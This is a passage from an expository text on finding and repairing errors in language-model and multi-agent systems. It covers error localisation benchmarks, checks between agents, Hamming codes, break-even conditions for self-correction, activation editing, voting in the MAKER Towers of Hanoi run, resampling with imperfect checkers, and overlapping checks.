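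The models' low accuracy on the Chinese runs probably reflects many false alarms, since they flagged most of the runs that contained errors. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and HY3-Preview, scored exactly 50% and never answered "uncertain", as a model would if it gave the same verdict on every run. Flawed test data cannot explain the low scores. People who inspected a sample of the Chinese runs confirmed only 84.10% of the planted errors, but a perfect checker could still have scored about 92%. The Chinese and English runs come from different sources, so language may not be the reason for the gap in accuracy between them.

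The next table compares the three studies on finding the first wrong step.

| Study | Leading models tested | Errors | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | natural | 14.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | natural | 42.7% |
| Qiu and colleagues, English | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | planted | 76.16% of flagged runs |

Newer models are probably better at this, but the table cannot show by how much, because the runs differ in length and difficulty and the 76.16% leaves out every faulty run that the model failed to flag. Good results with planted agent errors are also weak evidence about real ones. Accuracy on HaluCheck's English agent runs, where the errors were planted, had almost no relation to accuracy on the natural errors in AgentHallu (a correlation of 0.17 across the 14 models), although precision and recall, taken separately, were related across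 the two benchmarks.

Even unreliable verdicts can help developers find which part of a system causes failures, because some mistakes cancel out over many runs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often GPT-4o named each member of Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, as the cause of a failure. It named the web-browsing agent most often whether it processed the logs whole, step by step or by repeated halving, and human experts also named that agent most often. A developer could conclude that the browsing agent needs work without knowing where any particular run went wrong.

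These counts do not show what is wrong inside the agent, and some causes lie outside the agents. In the nightly summaries described earlier, an investigator who looked only at the language models' steps would have found the first absurd sentence but not the faulty logging function.

### Checks between agents

A system can avoid some of this searching by checking text each time one agent passes it to another. When a check finds an error, the error is in a short piece of text and has not yet spread. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied such checks in a chain of four agents that analyse company accounts. A Researcher extracts figures from official filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the previous agent's text.

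In one example, the Researcher reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the Writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the well-written result. A checker can compare the Researcher's figure directly with the filing, but would have to recalculate the growth rate because the filing doesn't contain it.

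To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output for 140 questions. They then tried to detect these errors after each agent, both with GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, and with a program that compares numbers with reference values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
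| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline happens before the Reviewer, which changes little. Some of it may happen because later agents leave figures out, a simpler explanation than disguise. In another experiment, without any checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers still appeared in the final report. A program cannot match a missing number, although a growth rate computed from it may remain.

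Singh and Pawar describe the process as a chain of four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible error. They assume that an error's chance of escaping the next check depends only on its current state, which makes the model a Markov chain. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the chances of escaping the checks after the first three agents, then

P(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

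The formula predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive, but the measured share was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and changes of format that the checks missed. A more basic problem is that each of the three rates is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text. The third check caught 37 errors, or 10.7% of 346, but only about 85 were still in the Writer's text at that point, so it caught roughly 43% of those. The figure of 0.893 therefore doesn't show that nine in ten errors are beyond recovery by then. The later checks also found very few errors that the first had missed, so multiplying the rates is doubtful as well.

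The main experiment compared three versions of the chain, all built on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Checks | Planted errors that survive | Reports without planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| One after each agent | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the tool, since the final check used the same program as the earlier ones. But the early checks also passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report errors, so it had little chance of reducing the number that remained. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back for correction.

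The choice of tool also made a large difference. On the Researcher's text, detection ranged from 51.4% with Llama 3 70B to 87.0% with Qwen3.5. That gap of 36 percentage points is wider than the 21 points GPT-4o lost between the first agent and the last. The experiment gives good evidence that early checks can stop most planted errors when they have access to reference values and can make corrections, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from timing alone.

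Late checks are at a disadvantage partly because this chain passes on only text. If the system kept the Researcher's notes, a final check could still compare them with the filing. Singh and Pawar did not test versions that cite a source for every figure. With such references, a checker could trace the 8.3% back to the two costs behind it and find the false one, even after the Writer had finished.

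## Repairing an error without making new ones

A check can show that a figure is wrong without showing what the right figure is. Suppose a sender transmits a single bit over a telephone line, where noise might flip it from 0 to 1. If the sender transmits the bit twice and the receiver gets 01, the receiver knows that one copy is wrong but not which. A third copy lets the receiver correct a single flip, because if 001 arrives and at most one copy flipped, the bit was 0.

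### Hamming's rule

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1950. A *code* is a set of valid messages, such as 000 and 111 for a bit sent three times. The distance between two messages is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's *minimum distance* *d* is the smallest distance between any two of its valid messages. A code can detect up to *d* − 1 errors in a message and correct up to half that number, rounded down.

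| Copies of the bit | *d* | Errors detected | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

If any two valid messages differ in at least *d* positions, fewer than *d* flips cannot turn one into another, so the receiver gets an invalid message and can tell that an error occurred. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, which is certain to be the original only if fewer than half of *d* positions flipped.

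Trying to correct an error can therefore be worse than only detecting it. Suppose two of the three copies flip, so that 000 arrives as 011. A receiver that only detects errors signals the sender to repeat the message, but one that corrects them changes 011 to 111 and passes on the wrong bit without a warning.

Engineers design error-correcting codes so that valid messages differ from each other in several symbols, but ordinary sentences with different meanings often differ in very few. "Revenue was $2.1 billion" and "Revenue was $2.4 billion" differ in one character and both are valid, so a checker can't detect the error from the sentence alone. It needs information from elsewhere, such as the source article, a database, or a vote among several answers.

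A model's output can be repaired only if the correct content is available, the edit leaves true content unchanged, and, if someone has already acted on the error, its effects can still be reversed.

### Supplying the right content

Sometimes the correct information is already in the model, as it apparently was for most of the errors Gemini 3.1 Pro located on HaluCheck. The system has to look up rarer facts. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. Its program extracts each formula or property from a model's answer and compares it with public databases. If the two differ, the program gives the model the database value and prompts it again.

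This cut the share of wrong molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. Across three kinds of claim, the models corrected 80% to 97% of the errors the program flagged. The detection rate varied much more, from 19% to 94%, so Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck. The high repair rates are not surprising, because the model only had to accept a value the program supplied.

Detecting errors was much less useful without the right values to replace them. For formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is compared with its elements, the program caught only 19% of the errors. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that asked the model the same question several times and flagged answers that varied. This raised detection to about 94%, but the error rate did not fall. The detector could not supply the right value, and only 46% of the flagged values were right after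 the model tried again. It also raised many false alarms, flagging 94% of the correct values from Claude Sonnet 5.

Checking against the wrong reference can lead a system to replace correct content. Polat and colleagues checked band gaps, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity, against a database of computed values. Their program flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 were correct experimental values, which differ systematically from computed ones.

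Correcting a figure does not update anything computed from it. In 52 tasks, such as working out a molecule's mass from its formula, checking and correcting only the underlying facts did not improve the final answers. Accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be chance. When the program also recalculated the final quantity and gave it to the model, accuracy rose to 90%.

### The break-even point

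A repair layer changes right answers as well as wrong ones, and right answers are usually far more common. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims and 5% of them are wrong. The checker flags 80% of the wrong claims, and the repairer fixes 60% of those. The checker also flags 10% of the right claims, and the repairer spoils 30% of those.

| | Claims | Flagged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 400 | 240 fixed |
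| Right | 9,500 | 950 | 285 spoiled |

The system now makes 500 − 240 + 285 = 545 wrong claims. The error rate has risen from 5% to 5.45%, even though the checker finds most of the errors and the repairer fixes most of those it finds.

Polat and colleagues state the calculation as a formula. Let *e*₀ be the error rate before repair, *r*_d the share of errors that the checker flags, and *r*_p the share of flagged errors that the repairer fixes. Let φ be the share of right claims that the checker flags, and ρ the share of those that the repairer spoils. The new error rate is

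*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *r*_d*r*_p) + (1 − *e*₀)φρ

The first term counts errors that remain and the second counts new ones. In the example, cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 5% would lower the error rate to about 4%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, combines detection and repair into two rates. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that become wrong. If *p* is the share of answers that are right at the start, revision helps only if

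*c* > γ × *p*/(1 − *p*)

When 75% of the answers are right, repair raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than 3 times the corruption rate. When 95% are right, it must be more than 19 times as high. In the example, the correction rate *c* is 48% and the corruption rate γ is 3%, so *c* is 16 times as high, which is enough at 75% accuracy but not at 95%. At 95%, even a repairer that fixed every error would do net harm if it spoiled more than one right answer in 19.

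The same repair layer can therefore help one model and harm a better one. If 20% of the 10,000 claims were wrong, the layer would fix 960 of them and make 240 correct claims wrong, which would lower the error rate to 12.8%. If the generator's error rate is below about 5.9%, the layer introduces more errors than it fixes.

Polat and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied their method to physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all of them right at first, so the method could only lower their accuracy, which fell to 97.1% and 94.3%. The drop disappeared for these two models after the researchers corrected an outdated reference value.

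### Models that revise their own answers

The easiest way to repair an answer is to ask the model to check it again. In an influential 2023 study, Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. As Reitich recounts, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. When the researchers used the answer key so that the model revised only wrong answers, the number rose to 195. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so without the key the model must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

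Tyen and colleagues, also in 2023, studied finding errors separately from fixing them. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), they found that models could repair an error when told where it was but could not find it themselves. A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no consensus on when self-correction works.

Locating an error helps a model correct it only if the location is right. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models locate their own errors in school mathematics and then try to fix them. With these locations as hints, the share of wrong answers that GPT-3.5 fixed fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's share fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li says that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 errors with hints and 5 without, out of only 30. Claude 3 Haiku recognised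 only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it fixed 29% when asked to verify them, probably by solving some problems afresh. Li tested correction only on wrong answers, so the experiment does not show how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones.

Newer tests measure both. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise their answers without outside help in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. One test, SAT, gives a logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)" and asks which statements to make true and which false so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. BBEH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. The table gives all figures as shares of all questions.

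| Model and test | Right before | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

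On SAT, revision corrects errors and loses almost no right answers, because a model can test its solution against the formula and leave it alone if it works. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 first answered 13.5% of the questions correctly. Revision raised its overall score but lost 8.5 percentage points of those right answers. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, which the model had no reason to keep. Stav and colleagues also found that gains on BBEH tasks tended to be larger when the answers were easier to check.

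Revision also works well when the model writes something a computer can run. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning puzzles into logic programs. Their average score was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them.

Three other studies give enough figures to calculate a break-even point, the initial accuracy above which revision would do more harm than good. *AMTFV* (2026) uses software tools to check mathematical answers from seven models, and *BiVerify* (2026) checks mathematical solutions both forwards and backwards. *AhaPro* (2026) examines how models change their answers to Chinese picture puzzles. The last column of the next table gives the break-even points, calculated from Reitich's condition.

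| Test | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BiVerify* | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| *AMTFV* | 18% | 3% | 87% |
| *AhaPro*, Qwen 3.8 Max | 23% | 6% | 79% |
| Stav and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 16% | 27% | 37% |

All four helped in their own tests, where the models started with many wrong answers. None would help a model that is already right 95% of the time if the two rates stayed the same. But the rates may change, since Reitich found that both vary with problem difficulty. Gains also differ between current models on the same puzzles. Qwen 3.8 Max improved by 8.4 percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fixed 3 of 99 wrong answers and made no net gain once *AhaPro* excluded a correction between two nearly identical idioms.

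Many recent models already reconsider their work before answering. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that 22% to 35% of the self-corrections by reasoning models begin without any visible error. This may explain why the benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* found that additional self-correction methods improved such models only a little further.

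Reconsidering an answer for longer can also do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which a model, R1-32B, solved a competition problem but got it wrong when it had more room to reason. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly abandoned the right answer. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer, 220, then raised the possibility of double-counting and changed the answer to 198. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem over repeated rounds. When models chose which answers to revise, they failed to recognise many right ones and eventually broke more answers than they fixed.

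Help from another model can make a model's answers more or less accurate. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by a weaker model, Mistral, for 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones.

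### Editing the model while it writes

A system can also intervene before the answer is complete, by changing the model's activations or its choice of the next token. According to *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026), activations can reveal errors well, but editing them often damages correct answers. The paper calls this problem the *Detection-Correction Asymmetry*.

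The experiments used four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on test sets in which half of the original answers were right. One existing method, ITI, pushes activations in a direction associated with truthful answers. When the researchers applied it to every token on TriviaQA, the share of right answers fell from 50% to 2%.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore added a detector that estimates how typical the model's current activations are of truthful text. The system intervenes only when they look unusual. It then takes several likely next tokens, estimates how unusual the activations would be after each one, and favours tokens that are both probable and bring the activations back towards normal.

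When Nielsen and colleagues ran the correction method without the gate, it damaged 53.7% of the answers that were originally right (the *corruption rate*). The gate protected 79.3% of right answers (the *preservation rate*) and failed to protect about 21%. These rates are easy to misread because the abstract presents both as achievements of the full system, although the 53.7% was measured without the gate, its main safeguard. Both rates varied widely, with standard deviations of about 25 percentage points.

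The gate clearly helped in these tests. On TriviaQA, 50% of answers were right at the start. The method left 49% right without the gate and 72% with it. But half of the answers were wrong to begin with, so the method had many errors to fix. If only 5% had been wrong and the gate had still failed to protect 21% of the right answers, about 20% of all answers would have ended up wrong even if the method had fixed every original error. A stricter gate might do better, but it would probably also miss more errors.

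Detection and correction can differ even when they use the same score. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, study *world models*, which predict what a scene will look like next so that a robot or other agent can plan its actions. They added noise to real scenes, in the compressed form that the world model uses, and trained a network to find the way back. For any predicted scene, the network then produces an arrow for each patch of the image:

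- The overall length of the arrows indicates whether the prediction contains an error.
- The longest arrows indicate which patches are wrong.
- The directions of the arrows indicate how to change those patches.

In two simulated environments, the score detected faulty predictions with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. Following the arrows improved nearly every prediction, but reduced the average error by only 6.4% and 3.0%. The method can move an impossible scene, such as one where an object has jumped across the room, towards a possible one. If the predicted scene is possible but isn't what happens, no arrow leads to the right one. Hamming's receiver likewise can't recover the original message when enough bits flip to turn it into another valid one.

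### Effects that outlast the correction

Alrasheed and colleagues point out that a planner may act on a false prediction before the error becomes apparent. Correcting the prediction afterwards does not undo its effects. For example, correcting an invoice total from 1,243.56 to 1,234.56 does not reverse any payment already made.

If the wrong total is still in a draft email, the system can replace it completely. Some email programs also hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", so the user can still cancel it and correct the total. Once another company's server has accepted the message, the sender generally cannot delete it. A second email can give the right total, but it only helps if the customer reads it before relying on the first one. If the first email also revealed another customer's prices, a later email cannot undo the disclosure.

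A payment is often easier to reverse, because one sum of money can replace another. If the company overpaid a regular supplier by 9.00, the supplier can deduct it from the next invoice. If the money went to the wrong account, the bank can ask for it back, but the account holder may refuse or have already spent it. Even a full refund does not undo every effect. For example, employees may have been paid late because the mistaken payment left too little money for wages.

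A correct repair has little value if it comes after an irreversible step. The system can check an email or payment before sending it, or hold it for an hour so that a slower check has time to finish. The delay does not help with errors that no one notices until a customer complains.

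## Repetition, voting and overlapping checks

A system can avoid some repairs by asking for each answer several times before acting on it. As with three copies of a bit, the right answer usually wins a vote if errors are rare and unrelated. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake.

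### A million moves

Their test was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Cognizant, the technology company whose laboratory led the work, reports in its post *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

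Long runs are hard because small error rates add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of reaching move 693 without a mistake. Over the whole 20-disk puzzle, it would make about a thousand mistakes.

The system, called MAKER, makes each move a separate task for a new call to the model:

- The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for choosing the next move. The procedure alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.
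- The model replies with one move and the resulting position.
- A program discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format.
- The remaining replies count as votes. Two replies vote for the same answer only if they match exactly.
- When one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, the system accepts it and uses the new position in the next prompt.

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers. In replies of normal length, its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. They set *k* to 3 and the maximum reply length to 750 tokens. The full run took at least 3.1 million replies, and every move was correct. Of the commercial models they compared, GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted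 it was less reliable.

Discarding long replies helps because length is a sign of faulty reasoning. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, the chance that it was wrong rose to around 10%. At move 539,011, one reply failed to account for disk 1 lying on disk 2, so it listed three legal moves where the procedure allows one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. The format rules also include an exact check that rejects any position in which one of the 20 disks is missing or appears twice, but the program does not check whether the move is legal.

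### The voting formula

The formula behind MAKER assumes that each reply is right with probability *p*, and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes spread over several answers are less likely to win.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, and its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Now replace every right vote with a wrong one and every wrong vote with a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead, and its probability is (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*) × *p*^*w*. The original sequence is more likely than the new one by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *w* is. The right answer is therefore more likely to win than the wrong one by the same factor. One of the two eventually wins, so

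P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 votes, so the chance of solving a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error is about 34%. With *k* = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million votes, and the chance of a flawless run rises to about 99%. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, *k* = 3 is enough to give a 99.9% chance of a flawless run.

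The next table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle. It gives the lead needed for a 95% chance of a flawless run and the average number of votes per move at that lead.

| Chance that a reply is right | Lead needed | Votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |

Longer tasks need few extra votes. If replies are right 99% of the time, raising *k* by one allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success.

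The small steps are essential to this result. If each reply had to give 1,000 moves and the model got each move right 99% of the time, only about one reply in 23,000 would be flawless. Voting could still find the right answer, because the wrong replies would rarely match each other, but it would take a huge number of replies before the right ones matched. The run would cost about 17,000 times as much as one with a single move per reply, according to the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues.

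### When the most common answer is wrong

If *p* is exactly 0.5, the right answer wins half the time, however large *k* is. If *p* is below 0.5, raising *k* for safety makes the right answer less likely to win. When 40% of replies are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins 40% of the time with *k* = 1, 23% with *k* = 3, and under 2% with *k* = 10.

The right answer can win a vote with fewer than half of the replies if the wrong replies are split among several answers. For example, if 40% of replies are right and six wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer will usually win. It is likely to lose only if a single wrong answer is more common.

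The prompt can determine whether a model is accurate enough for voting to help. In *maker-rs*, an informal reimplementation of MAKER with a self-assessed scorecard, GPT-5 mini had less than 50% accuracy per move on Towers of Hanoi with a bare prompt, so voting failed. With worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, accuracy was about 95%. This is weak evidence, but it fits the formula, since voting became useful only after a better prompt made most replies right.

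A model can have a low average error rate and still get some steps wrong most of the time. Suppose it is nearly perfect on every move of the puzzle except one, where only 40% of its replies are right and the wrong replies are all the same. Its average error rate barely changes, but the chance of a flawless run drops to 23% with *k* = 3 and to 16% with *k* = 4.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. With an error rate near 1 in 1,000, each test would contain only about ten errors. The result suggests that most errors do not repeat. But if the model consistently got one particular move out of a million wrong, a sample of this size would have less than a 1% chance of including it.

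The full run contained repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the researchers allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens and used a lenient program that repaired bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies removed some of the repeated errors but not all.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide, far more than any other move. Disk 14 was at the bottom of the third peg, but some replies treated it as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies agreed on the wrong move but gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as votes for two different answers. If it had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted together. The right answer won, and its lead grew as the researchers drew more replies afterwards.

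For factual questions, repeated errors are a more serious problem. Tan and colleagues found many wrong answers that a model gave 16 times out of 16, and MAKER would accept such an answer after the first three votes. If the model never learned a fact, its guesses may be scattered, but MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is far enough ahead, so it eventually accepts a guess. A limit on the number of votes would let the system decline to answer instead, much as Kalai and colleagues had models abstain on SimpleQA when two answers disagreed.

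Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make errors less alike. How much the errors of different models differ is a separate question.

### What the puzzle makes easy

Cognizant describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Every call received the procedure, and the researchers had defined in advance what counts as a step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could carry out the same procedure without error. They chose the puzzle because its length is easy to increase and the right move is always known. This makes it a good test of reliability, but it does not show whether other tasks can be divided in the same way.

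A report on TechCorp's results has no such list of steps. Two good sentences about its revenue would seldom match word for word, so the system would need a model to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that model could make mistakes too. The plan could also be wrong, for example by comparing revenue with the wrong quarter's forecast. Voting on each step helps the system carry out the plan accurately, but it doesn't correct the plan.

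Reading totals from invoices is better suited to voting, because the answers are short and exact. Voting would usually remove random errors such as transposed digits. But if a supplier prints a subtotal where most invoices have the total, most replies may give the subtotal.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model finds the steps itself. The model splits a problem into two simpler ones and proposes a way to combine their answers, and the system votes on the split, the solutions to the smallest parts and the combined answer. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. A person therefore does not always have to supply the steps, although multiplication has well-known methods for dividing it up and a single exact answer.

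The 20-disk result comes from one run. A system that succeeded only half the time could easily have succeeded on that run too, so the claim that MAKER is highly reliable rests mainly on the formula and the measured error rates.

### Trying again until a checker accepts

Voting cannot find a right answer that rarely appears. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) generated 10,000 solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics problems and found that, for many of them, right answers appeared but too rarely to win a majority vote. With a checker that recognised right answers, the system could instead keep generating solutions until the checker accepted one, a method called *resampling*.

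The result depends on how often the checker accepts wrong solutions. Let *r* be the chance that an attempt is right and the checker accepts it, and *w* the chance that it is wrong and the checker accepts it. Then the share of accepted solutions that are right is

*r* / (*r* + *w*)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept a solution, but they do not make an accepted solution more likely to be right. Suppose a checker accepts every right solution and 5% of wrong ones. Then 95% of accepted solutions are right on a problem the model gets right half the time, but only 17% are right on a problem it gets right once in 100 attempts.

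For a set of 50 problems of each kind, the results after different numbers of attempts are:

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| Unlimited | 56.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 |

The system solves most of the easier problems within a few attempts. Most later attempts go to the hard problems, where most of the solutions the checker accepts are wrong. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts, even ignoring the compute they use.

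Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their checkers were the *unit tests* of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task with each model. They counted a solution as falsely accepted if it passed the original tests but failed extended versions of the benchmarks, which contain many more tests.

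Weaker models produced more of these false solutions. For some weaker models, the share of accepted solutions that were right was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt without a checker, so no number of attempts could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the false solutions came from tasks with poor original tests, which suggests that better tests would raise the maximum accuracy that repeated attempts can reach.

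In a second experiment on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each correct solution and deducted between zero and eight points for each wrong solution that was accepted. When wrong solutions carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. The experiment ignored the cost of computing, so the limit on useful attempts came entirely from false acceptances.

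The models in these tests are old, and newer ones solve many of the same tasks at the first attempt. But the ceiling follows from the formula, so it applies to any model whose checker accepts some wrong answers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of mathematical solutions with grading by people. The automatic scores were too high, and the gap remained when the system generated more solutions. False acceptances were more common on harder problems, as in the example above.

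A sound checker removes the ceiling, because *w* is then zero and every accepted solution obeys the rule. It can reject many right solutions and still be useful, because the system can try again. If it rejects nine out of ten right solutions, the system needs about ten times as many attempts but accepts no more errors. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as an example of sound checkers.

### Checks that overlap

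Resampling throws away a rejected solution and starts again. If the solution has several parts, a set of overlapping checks may identify the bad part. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse this with the mathematics of error-correcting codes. In these codes, a receiver can compute a missing bit from the other bits in the same group and a rule that the whole group must satisfy. In the paper's model, the bits are claims that are either right or wrong, and the rules are checks on groups of claims.

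They illustrate it with a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers *n* and *m* is even:

1. Since *n* is even, *n* = 2*k* for some integer *k*.
2. Since *m* is even, *m* = 2*j* for some integer *j*.
3. So *n* + *m* = 2*k* + 2*j* = 2(*k* + *j* + 1).
4. Since *k* + *j* + 1 is an integer, *n* + *m* is even.

Step 3 is wrong because 2*k* + 2*j* equals 2(*k* + *j*). In the model, step 4 counts as valid because its conclusion follows from step 3. One language model checks each step separately, and three other checkers test whether a group of steps fits together. A group passes only if every step in it is valid.

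| Checker | Steps covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step checker 1 | 1 | valid |
| Step checker 2 | 2 | valid |
| Step checker 3 | 3 | no verdict |
| Step checker 4 | 4 | no verdict |
| Group check A | 1, 2, 3 | fails |
| Group check B | 2, 3, 4 | runs out of time |
| Group check C | 1, 4 | passes |

The results prove that step 3 is wrong, even though no checker has reported it. Group check C passes, so step 4 is valid. Group check A fails, so at least one of steps 1, 2 and 3 is wrong. Steps 1 and 2 are valid, so the error must be in step 3.

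A passed check gives more information than a failed one because it clears every step in the group at once. A failed check identifies the bad step only when all the other steps in the group are known to be valid. This is how confirming the two items on the invoice showed that the total was wrong.

Small changes can prevent the checks from locating the error. If group check A also runs out of time, or returns its result in a format that the next program cannot read, no remaining check can expose the error in step 3. If step checker 2 gives no verdict, check A shows only that step 2 or step 3 is wrong. Running check B again would not help, because it covers both steps and would fail in either case. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call such a group of claims a *certificate-stopping set*, which stays unresolved however often the checkers exchange results.

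An extra check can resolve the group if it covers only one of the two steps. A check on steps 1 and 2 would pass, clearing step 2 and leaving step 3 as the error. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that suitable extra checks can remove all unresolved groups up to a chosen size, if the checks return their results. They also prove that the three causes of failure (missing verdicts on single claims, missing verdicts from group checks, and lost messages) do not combine into a single noise level. A designer therefore has to find out which cause is responsible before deciding what to improve.

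For large systems, the share of claims still unresolved after a given number of rounds can be calculated, assuming that each check covers only a few claims and the network contains few short loops. Under these conditions, no other way of combining the results locally can resolve a larger share without risking a false verdict.

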